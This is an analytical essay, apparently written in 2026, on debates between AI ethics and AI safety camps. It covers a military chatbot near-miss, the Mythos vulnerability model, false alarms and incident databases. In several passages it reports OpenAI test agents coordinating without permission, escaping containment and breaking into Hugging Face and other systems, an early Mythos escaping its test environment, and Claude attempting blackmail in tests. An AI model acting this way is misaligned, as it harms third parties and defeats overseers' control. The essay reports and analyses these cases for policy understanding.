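Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), whose headline misdates the incident, reprints part of Gebru and Bender's article. They argue that the government's reliance on error-prone chatbots nearly caused a catastrophe while people worried about "fictional superintelligent machines". They say the chatbots' makers encourage this reliance by marketing their products as close to superintelligent. In a Democracy Now! interview the same day, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that AI executives were lobbying to police themselves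 so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

Gebru and Bender are right that the reported failure did not require superintelligence, or even an autonomous agent. It is less clear that marketing caused it, since Australian officials relied on Robodebt's averages for years even though nobody had advertised them as intelligent.

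The journalist Sam Biddle (2026) makes a similar complaint in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. He notes that the laboratories' disclosures about rogue agents led to a flurry of proposed laws, including the "kill switch" bill, but that few people seemed to be asking the same questions of the Pentagon. Differences in the evidence explain some of this difference in attention. OpenAI had publicly admitted what its models did, whereas the ship report was an anonymous account of something that had happened months earlier.

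Biddle also complains that people who fear extinction are vague about how a language model could cause it. Yet he writes that the ship incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". For that to happen, a boarding would have to start a war, the war would have to become nuclear, and the nuclear war would have to kill everyone. He does not establish those steps any better than the people he criticizes establish theirs.

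### Gebru, Torres and the catastrophic-risk advocates

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres co-wrote a 2024 paper on the ideologies behind the race to build human-level AI, but they drew different lessons from the ship incident. In *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, Torres (2026) lists it with the Hugging Face intrusion, hacks by Anthropic's and Google's models, and viruses designed with the help of AI. Torres wants the companies' systems shut down immediately.

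Torres sounds like an ethics researcher when assigning blame, complaining that OpenAI removed guardrails, used a faulty test environment and has not been held accountable. Torres sounds more like a catastrophic-risk advocate about the stakes, but rejects that camp's usual goal of making superintelligence safe. Torres says alignment research cannot be the remedy, arguing that even a superintelligence its makers considered "safe" would probably disempower humanity and eventually lead to its extinction.

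Catastrophic-risk advocates have less reason to disown the ship incident than Gebru and Bender imply. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute released a short film in which AI in military command systems helps start a war between the United States and China. That year Ted Lieu, now the sponsor of the kill switch bill, co-sponsored a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* that analysts had warned of catastrophic miscalculations if armed forces adopted AI carelessly.

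The two camps can agree that the incident was dangerous, but their usual remedies would not have done much. A kill switch doesn't help when nobody has noticed a problem. Lieu's 2023 bill concerned nuclear weapons, but people here were about to order a conventional operation. Liability is a poor fit unless a company promised the military more than its chatbot could deliver, and the public doesn't know which company made the chatbot. Both camps would do better with a rule that analysts must label AI-written findings and that someone must check the original evidence before the military uses force.

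### Matching demands after the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face produced closer agreement. J.B. Branch works for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns mostly on corporate power. Covino and colleagues wrote their policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that focuses on risks from advanced AI. Branch and Covino's group published separately, but many of their demands overlap.

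| | Branch | Covino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | OpenAI's choices about the test and its safeguards | Very capable models, combined with gaps in alignment and control |
| Role of Congress | Hold hearings and obtain all incident reports | Put a list of questions to OpenAI and the wider industry |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory and standardized | Standard protocols that cover models used only inside a company |
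| Outside checks | Independent safety evaluations | Independent verification of companies' defensive research |
| Rules before use | Mandatory tests for models capable of autonomous hacking | Safety cases for high-stakes deployment |

Both also focus on the same gap in the story. Branch wants the public to learn what happened between Hugging Face repelling the attack and OpenAI discovering it. The first question Covino and colleagues suggest for Congress is whether OpenAI identified the breach before or after Hugging Face did.

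They can share these demands because an investigation does not require them to agree on a cause first. Covino and colleagues, for example, want to know how often models try to get around containment. The answer would help someone studying misalignment and would also test Branch's claim that the intrusion was foreseeable.

They agree less about what should follow. Branch argues that voluntary practices cannot substitute for public rules and that the industry's new security partnerships are not a form of accountability. Covino and colleagues want some requirements, but they would also extend an existing voluntary federal framework to models used internally. They want the government to give its agencies and operators of critical infrastructure access to the most capable hacking models for defence, and to consider setting a minimum amount of computing power for defensive research. A critic of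 corporate power might well see these measures as giving AI companies more customers.

The positions of Branch and IAPS are fairly easy to reconcile. Branch wrote about "frontier" systems and autonomous cyber operations in terms that a safety researcher would accept, and the IAPS memo makes no argument about extinction. Nguyen and colleagues at Princeton, who want to drop the word "misalignment", would be harder to reconcile with Miotti, who wants an international ban on superintelligence.

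### What made agreement possible

Grok's images and the Hugging Face intrusion each involved a named company and an identifiable victim, and each strengthened the case for a remedy that people in both camps already wanted. The ship report caused plenty of alarm but led to the least joint action of the three. CNN did not identify the chatbot, the operation never took place, and the report did not obviously support any existing campaign.

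Three incidents are too few to show which of these features matters most, but the suicide lawsuits suggest it is the remedy. Those cases involve specific companies and victims who draw wide sympathy, yet Soares used Raine's death to argue against building superintelligence, while the families asked for damages and safer products.

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute both opposed. The two institutes did not need to agree on which harms mattered most, because the ban would have blocked state laws against all of them. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

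This kind of agreement lasts only as long as the shared remedy is enough for both sides. People who expect ordinary corporate negligence and people who expect an AI takeover can agree on reporting rules and audits, but not on a halt to development. Gebru regards the extinction argument for drastic measures as a way for companies to inflate their importance, while someone who believes that argument will consider mandatory reporting far too weak.

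### How much their research overlaps

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for common ground between AI ethics and AI safety in 3,555 research papers. The 1,775 ethics papers come from the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The full set ends in July 2025, before all three incidents.

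They first labelled the risks and remedies in each paper, using its title and abstract. Both ethics and safety papers study opaque models, misleading benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use. The most striking overlap in remedies is work on learning human values and making systems follow them. Other subjects appear only or mainly in one field. For instance, only ethics papers discussed involving affected people in a system's design, while nearly all the work on tracing a model's internal computations came from safety papers.

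An AI model, GPT-6 Luna, then read the full papers and gave each one two scores from 1 to 4. One score measured how seriously the paper engaged with the other field, and the other measured how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 3 or 4 as high, which gives four categories:

- **Disengagement** (both scores low): 95.4% of papers.
- **Compartmentalized coexistence** (little engagement, but some combination of ideas): 72 papers.
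- **Critical bridging** (both scores high): 59 papers.
- **Radical confrontation** (serious engagement, but no combination of ideas): 32 papers.

The 95.4% figure is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they also score a narrow paper on image classifiers as disengaged if it had no reason to mention ethics. Roytburg and Miller used a less demanding keyword method and classified 9.5% of papers as mixed.

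The scoring is also less certain than it looks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, and their initial agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures don't measure independent agreement.

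Only 100 of the papers they checked came from the large disengaged group. Even if the model had made no mistakes on those 100, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and

0.03 × 3,364 ≈ 100 papers

That could increase the number of papers outside the disengaged group, currently 163, by more than half. Disengagement would still be by far the largest category.

Ethics papers were more likely to confront safety research (about 1.5%) than safety papers were to confront ethics (0.3%), but safety papers more often bridged the fields (2.1% against 1.2%). Papers that engaged with the other field mostly discussed whose values AI should serve and how to govern it. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, a subject of about 20% of the papers that did not engage with the other field.

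The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July worked together, which gives both camps a practical reason to study whether AI systems that are safe individually remain safe in a group. Only six of the papers that engaged with or combined the two fields discussed this question.

Research papers also differ in how often they discuss the oversight that Branch and IAPS both want. Among papers that bridged the two fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reports, but only one of the 21 from ethics did. Of the 26 ethics papers that confronted safety research, 7 discussed it. These numbers are small, but they suggest that ethics researchers often argue for oversight while criticizing the people most likely to support it.

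## What false alarms and false reassurances cost

Campaigners who warn about AI and executives who say it is under control both need people to believe them, and both can lose that trust. A false alarm is a warning of harm that does not come, and a false reassurance is a claim of safety followed by harm. The usual fear is that people who hear false alarms will ignore the next warning, which may be true. Two of the best-known alarms about AI came from developers warning about their own models.

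### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, explained that people might use the model to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" (quoted in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*). OpenAI first released a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones over the following months.

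Many academics disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), language researchers mostly complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. MIT Technology Review (2019) found AI researchers divided over whether the decision was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

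OpenAI released the full model that November. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that the feared harms had not appeared and that alternatives were already available. People now cite GPT-2 mainly as an example of a company calling a weak model "too dangerous to release". Clark's statement was more tentative, calling the decision to withhold the model an experiment and saying that OpenAI was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

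The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, but it holds up better as a forecast about language models. In a mild example, The Decoder quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, recalling in 2026 that his team had for a time received AI-written security reports that were obviously wrong, before a sudden change. Such later harms don't make the original warning right, because a warning can hardly fail if any later harm from any later model counts in its favor.

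### Claude Mythos, 2026

Anthropic's warning seven years later was much more specific. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would misuse them, and said the consequences "could be severe". It gave access to the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

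Anthropic also offered evidence, which OpenAI had mostly lacked in 2019. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another flaw in the video library FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution was warranted this time.

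Anthropic reported in its 22 May update that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects had found another 6,202 that Mythos rated serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and serious. Software maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them so far.

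In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move". He was suspicious of the data and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Anthropic's Mythos model was better than other models at finding flaws, but he gave no evidence. Anthropic cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. While testing Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

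Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, published the most detailed criticism in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), which examined the project's public ledger after nearly five months. Of 26,153 findings, Anthropic had listed 2,736, and only 202 of those were marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed, a discrepancy Garrity could not explain. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

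So Anthropic's model exaggerated the severity, but not by enough to empty the claim. If the maintainers' stricter standard applied to all 6,202 of the open-source flaws that Mythos rated serious, the number that were both real and serious would be about

6,202 × 0.906 × (51.3 ÷ 91.5) ≈ 3,150

This is rough, because the maintainers had rated only a small and possibly unusual part of the total. It still leaves "thousands".

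It is harder to say whether the severe consequences followed. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%, close to the rate for flaws in general. Recorded Future (2026), another security company, concluded that AI mostly helped attackers do what they already did. But both analyses cover the first half of the year, when few outsiders had a model like Mythos. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in confirmed that a second company's models could carry out a serious attack, though no malicious user was involved. In November a Fortune headline carried a security expert's warning of a "vulnpocalypse" after four major American systems broke in six days. The headline doesn't establish that AI was the cause, but it is a reason not to count Mythos as a false alarm yet.

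Anthropic weakened its own warning on 9 June by releasing Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had repeated as late as 22 May that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. It may have made fast progress in the 18 days before the release, or its safeguards may have been nearly finished when it wrote that. Either way, people who suspected a sales campaign could cite the timing. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) has a caption saying that Anthropic had deemed Mythos "too dangerous to release", the same phrase often used about GPT-2.

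### "AI civilizations"

The next dispute was about vocabulary. In late August 2026, a few days after the two long reports on the Hugging Face intrusion, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay called *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. He promised to explain the incident in plain English. He wrote that three secret AI civilizations arose one after another at OpenAI, and that the third took over part of the company.

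According to *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026), Patel compared one coordinating agent to Philip II of Macedon and another to Alexander the Great, called others "brave comrades", and described shutting agents down as a form of death. Neither report used the word "civilizations".

The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the essay "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reprints the core of his objection. Seth accepts that the agents did unexpectedly bad things, but denies that they felt, wanted or assumed anything, or that they could die. He thinks that describing them this way does three kinds of damage:

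1. It distracts attention from OpenAI's lax containment and testing.
2. It leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did.
3. It encourages calls for AI rights, on the grounds that agents might suffer.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, endorsed all this. He also quoted the investor Jared Kubin, who described the supposed civilizations as agents writing text files to a shared drive that OpenAI had left open to them. In The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility*, Robert Hart argued that word choice can shift responsibility for the intrusion from a company to the AI it built. The researcher Johannes Klingebiel had made a similar point about the phrase "going rogue" to Straight Arrow in July.

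In an addendum quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Patel answered that he would call an alien species a civilization if over a thousand of its members organized themselves in secret like this, and that the agents' behaviour makes no sense without concepts such as intention and collaboration. Jack Clark, who explained the GPT-2 decision and is now at Anthropic, called the essay excellent in *Import AI 471* (2026). The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026), considers it a category error to think AI might be sentient, but largely agrees that picturing "guys living in computers" prepares people better than refusing to.

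The software engineer Goedecke gives the best version of this defence in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. People say that a chess program is trying to protect its king because this helps them predict its next move, and nobody concludes that the program is anxious. Treating agents as human-like would have led someone to expect the hierarchy, persuasion and occasional refusals that occurred, while treating them as ordinary software would not. Goedecke adds that human-like language excuses nobody, since OpenAI would still be to blame if a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face.

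Taking Patel's claims one at a time resolves much of this dispute. The evidence supports his claim that agents coordinated without permission and that some gave up their own chance of passing the test to help others, but not his claims about what they felt. "Civilization" is a metaphor for the agents' behavior, but it also strongly suggests those feelings, so it would have been better to say that they "collaborated."

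Seth goes too far in the other direction when he compares the agents to water running down a slope, simply following their code. Nobody coded them to attack Hugging Face, their written instructions prohibited it, and a few of them declined. He also offers no measurement to support his first kind of damage, which is an empirical claim. The official inquiries into OpenAI went ahead after the essay, so it evidently did not make everyone forget the company.

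Patel's reading spread. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) collects examples, including Representative Ted Lieu's statement that the agents "had kamikaze agents" and a Time article about a turning point for human culture. Higgins blames commentators for repeating companies' advertising, which is the criti-hype complaint. But he wrongly says that the agents were coordinating as instructed. The outside investigators Wijk and colleagues reported that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Olson, in a column about careful language, dates the attack on Hugging Face from May to late July, although it lasted from 11 to 13 July. Errors that make an incident sound duller or more familiar tend to attract less mockery than "civilizations" did, but they can mislead people just as much.

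### The warnings OpenAI reportedly set aside

While commentators argued over Patel's metaphors, New York Times reporters were investigating what OpenAI's managers had known. Their 29 September article, which Marcus (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the intrusion. The employees worried that nobody was appropriately monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security measures.

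This is more damaging than the alarm of 27 June, when on-call staff misread an ambiguous signal, because the two employees had identified the right weakness, the lack of monitoring, in advance. The agents also reached beyond Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into an account at another service.

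Marcus wants OpenAI's management replaced. He also ridicules Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, for vouching for the AI companies. In Marcus's paraphrase, Huang said he knew these companies and they would not ship a product with a problem. Even if that were true, it would have been no protection in July, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to ship.

In the executives' defense, nobody outside the company knows how many other warnings they received that year, or how many came to nothing. A warning that came true is easy to pick out afterwards. But the employees were asking for monitoring, which is a small burden compared with a break-in at another company, and the executives reportedly replied about the schedule without disputing the risk.

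According to Barrientos's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?*, about a dozen OpenAI employees flagged a ChatGPT user's violent scenarios in June 2025 and debated what to do. The company chose not to alert the authorities, and eight months later the user carried out a mass shooting. The decision was hard because a company that reported every violent fantasy would send the police to a great many harmless people on false alarms.

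Outsiders could also have noticed the danger earlier. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that nothing about the July incidents was particularly new, and that nearly all the would-be warning shots of the previous nine months had gone unheeded. In April, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos had escaped a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its method on public websites.

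### Why reassurance is the safer bet for a reputation

Some invented numbers show why people who warn and people who reassure do not run the same risk. Suppose that 5% of new AI systems are dangerous. A skilled warner raises the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones, and also, mistakenly, about 10% of the safe ones. When this person gives a warning, the chance that the system is dangerous is

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 32%

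A noisier warner also catches 90% of the dangers but raises the alarm about 40% of safe systems. The same calculation then gives 0.045 ÷ 0.425, or about 11%. A third person never warns about anything. Over 1,000 systems, 50 of them dangerous, their records would look like this:

| | Skilled warner | Noisy warner | Always says "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught, out of 50 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| False alarms, out of 950 | 95 | 380 | 0 |
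| Chance of danger after a warning | 32% | 11% | no warnings given |
| Chance of danger after "safe" | 0.6% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Share of judgements that are correct | 90% | 62% | 95% |

The person with no skill, who calls every system safe, has the best record. He is right 95% of the time, but a listener learns nothing from him because the chance of danger is 5% both before and after he speaks. He also has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of judging ten systems without a mistake. The skilled warner will probably look like a crank, because two out of three of the warnings are wrong.

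The noisy warner is still useful in some cases. If a precaution fully prevents the harm, it is worth taking whenever its cost is less than the chance of danger multiplied by the damage. The damage must therefore be at least about three times the cost of the precaution after a warning from the skilled person, a little over nine times after one from the noisy person, and 20 times with no warning. Extra monitoring during a hacking test would probably meet all three thresholds, but a halt to AI development is so expensive that whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on how good the warner is.

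In real AI incidents, nobody knows the 5%, and people often can't agree afterwards whether an alarm was false. A precaution that works also makes the warning look mistaken. If defenders patch the flaws Mythos found before attackers use them, the lack of attacks will look the same as if the flaws had never mattered.

### What tornado warnings suggest

Weather researchers have tested for a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people stop listening. They generally use the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no event follows. In the invented example above, it is 68% for the skilled warner and 89% for the noisy one. For American tornado warnings, which come from a respected public service, it is about 75%, slightly worse than the skilled warner's.

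The strongest evidence for the effect comes from tornado deaths and injuries. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, using a regression to adjust for other differences between them. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, depending on the area and period used to calculate the ratio. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the regression didn't account for.

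Survey results are mixed. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action, although their perception of the ratio did not match the actual one. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual ratio did not predict whether people took shelter. Oddly, people who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less and were less inclined to respond to a hypothetical warning. Their study covered missed tornadoes as well as false alarms, so false reassurances seem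 to reduce trust too.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, in which people decided whether to salt a town's roads and faced a large penalty if untreated roads froze. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt turned out to be unnecessary. People made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low, and reducing it slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more than reducing false alarms.

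These studies suggest that the cry wolf effect is real but smaller and less reliable than the fable implies. Simmons and Sutter's result deserves the most weight because it is based on casualties rather than intentions. The road-salting experiment has the most practical lesson for people who warn about AI, which is to include a probability. "Not sure that it is the right decision" was a fair description of OpenAI's position in 2019, but it didn't include one.

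Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to AI warnings. One official agency issues them, and everyone knows within the hour whether the tornado came. AI warnings come from rival groups, some of which sell the product, and it may take years to learn whether a warning was right. Nobody appears to have tested whether a failed AI warning makes people discount the next one. The nearest evidence is on whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, in which reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias.

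### Whether one camp's mistake discredits the others

A false alarm should lower trust in the person who raised it, though by less than people might think. Suppose a listener can't tell whether a warner is the skilled or the noisy one from the example and considers both equally likely. A warning then means a 16% chance of danger. If it proves false, the listener should be 80% sure that the warner is the noisy one, because the noisy one raises four times as many false alarms. Even so, the chance of danger when the same person next gives a warning only falls to 12%.

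That drop should extend to someone else only to the degree that the two share evidence, methods or motives. OpenAI's mistake about GPT-2 was a fair reason for some extra doubt about Mythos, since both warnings came from companies with products to promote, and Clark had moved from one to the other. It didn't justify doubting an ethics researcher's audit of a hiring tool. Patel's metaphors are also no reason to doubt the counts of agents and messages in the report he was popularizing, which anyone can read directly.

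Listeners don't always separate sources this carefully. The Bluesky users whom Platformer criticized in July dismissed a real intrusion as marketing, partly because the story made the company's model look so good. Years of boastful warnings from developers may have taught them to dismiss such stories, but this is a guess, since people have plenty of other reasons to distrust technology companies.

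Many critics reject one alarm while raising another. Seth thinks the agents' escape shows the need for much better containment. Marcus mocks the civilizations but wants serious regulation because the consequences of leaving OpenAI alone "could be literally disastrous". Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, says the press's obsession with doomsday distracts from the deadlier fact that public-interest regulators no longer function. If he is right about that, catastrophic-risk advocates should be alarmed too, because most of what they ask for depends on those regulators.

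## How incident databases and reporting rules decide what counts

Measuring how often AI causes harm, or how often warnings about it prove right, requires a record of what happened. Several organisations keep such records, but they disagree about which events to include. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

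### From news story to entry

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive launched in 2020, relies on human editors. Under the rules in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), an incident is an alleged event of harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. It becomes an entry roughly as follows:

1. A newspaper, court, regulator or company publishes an account of the event.
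2. Somebody submits that account as a report, with its date and full text.
3. An editor searches the database. If the event is already there, the report joins the existing entry.
4. If not, the editor asks five questions. Is there a specific event? Is there an identifiable AI system? Did the system help cause the event? Was there harm or a credible near miss? Is the evidence adequate?
5. The editor writes a title and a short description, then names the alleged developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use) and the harmed party.
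6. Outside researchers may add their own classifications.

To judge cause, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If CNN's account is right, the planned boarding of the Chinese ship should qualify, because officials checked the evidence and called it off. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually would not qualify.

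The rules normally exclude forecasts, thought experiments and errors that stay inside testing. That leaves out much of the laboratory evidence cited by people who warn of catastrophic risk, such as Claude's attempted blackmail. The rules also exclude general criticism without a specific event, which is a bigger problem for AI ethics researchers. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, called the definition "eventy" after a backlog of submissions failed to meet it. The database now has a separate category, "issues", for harms that have yet to occur or that nobody has detected. But some harms never occur as single events. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives two examples: AI's energy use and the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

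The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, leaves this work to language models. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service first groups articles about the same happening. A small model discards the irrelevant groups, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, where harm has occurred, or hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then label each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two out of three articles look like hazards, the event becomes a hazard, so the way journalists describe an event helps decide whether the OECD records any harm. (All the models are OpenAI's, including those that classify incidents involving OpenAI.)

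The OECD would probably call the ship episode a hazard, while the AI Incident Database would call it an incident.

### Four collections compared

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts events that involve no AI, so it can include Robodebt without anyone having to decide whether averaging someone's income counts as AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists risks that researchers have described, whether or not they have happened.

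| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor | MIT AI Risk Repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Actual harm (incident) or plausible harm (hazard) | A risk described in research |
| Unit of count | An event, however many reports it has | An incident or controversy | A group of news articles | A risk |
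| Size | Entry numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026 | The largest crowdsourced collection, according to a 2025 study | 10 or 30 new entries a day | Over 1,600 risks |
| Main categories | Developer, deployer, harmed party, system | Sector, technology, purpose, ethical issue | Type of harm, industry, those affected, AI principle | Seven domains, plus who caused the risk, intent and timing |

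The OECD gives both daily figures on the same page without reconciling them. At 10 a day the monitor would add about 3,650 entries a year, and at 30 almost 11,000.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, the 2025 study in the table, examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC. It argues that existing classifications do little to prevent further incidents because they leave out causes and the parties responsible, so it adds fields for both.

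MIT also runs a tracker in which a language model applies the repository's categories to reports from the AI Incident Database. MIT says about half of the incidents were caused intentionally. But in an older set of 100 incidents from the same database, 72 were labelled as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as deliberate or expected. The mix of incidents has probably changed, since making deepfake videos is now the most common purpose of the systems in MIT's tracker. The definitions also differ, so neither figure shows how much AI harm is deliberate.

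### CSET's six harm mechanisms

Hoffmann developed her categories from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, then tested them on a random sample of 200. Three involve somebody who intends harm:

- **Harm by design.** The developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app for making fake nude pictures. Weapons also count, even when their use is lawful.
- **AI misuse.** A user turns a system to harmful ends that its developer did not intend.
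- **Attacks on AI systems.** Somebody hacks or tricks a system, for instance to get around its safeguards.

The other three are unintentional:

- **AI failures.** The system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse over time or produces biased results.
- **Failures of human oversight.** The people supervising a system do not catch or correct its mistakes. In one British case, software flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid.
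- **Integration harm.** A system works as intended but does damage where it is used. Starbucks scheduled shifts with software that predicted how busy its shops would be, which left staff with unpredictable hours and pay.

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents in the random sample, more than any other mechanism. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. The difference affects the remedy, because a developer can add safeguards against misuse to an ordinary model but not to one that a criminal built.

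### Two incidents under three schemes

The Gemini images and the Hugging Face intrusion show how much an incident's classification depends on a database's fields. The table below uses the AI Incident Database's *Incident 645* for Gemini and *Incident 1604* for the intrusion. The OECD rows come from *Google Gemini AI Generates Biased and Offensive Outputs* (2024) and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The last row applies Hoffmann's definitions to both events and is not her own classification.

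| | Gemini's images | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: developer and deployer | Google | OpenAI |
| AI Incident Database: harmed party | General public | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| OECD: role of the AI | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| OECD: harm | Harm to communities or violation of rights | Disruption of critical infrastructure |
| CSET: mechanism | AI failure, integration harm or harm by design | AI failure and failure of human oversight |

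Every entry in the AI Incident Database has fields for a developer and a deployer, so entries usually name a company. But OpenAI and Google also appear as victims. Editors list OpenAI among the harmed parties, which is reasonable because its agents broke into its own systems too. The Gemini entry doesn't list Google as a harmed party, but its title and editor's note treat damage to Google's reputation as the main harm. Someone who blames either company for the incident might well object to treating it as a victim.

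By contrast, MIT's labels for the Gemini pictures give the cause as "AI" and the intent as "unintentional", although the same page names Google as developer and deployer. The labels also place the pictures under misinformation rather than discrimination. A critic who thinks Google wanted these pictures would dispute the cause and the intent, and one who thinks Gemini discriminated against white people would also dispute the misinformation label.

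The intrusion has no MIT labels yet, and it would be hard to label. MIT's intent field records whether the harm was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, which here depends largely on the cause chosen in another field. The attack looks intentional if the cause is "AI", because the agents planned it to help with a test, but unintentional if the cause is "human", because nobody at OpenAI wanted it.

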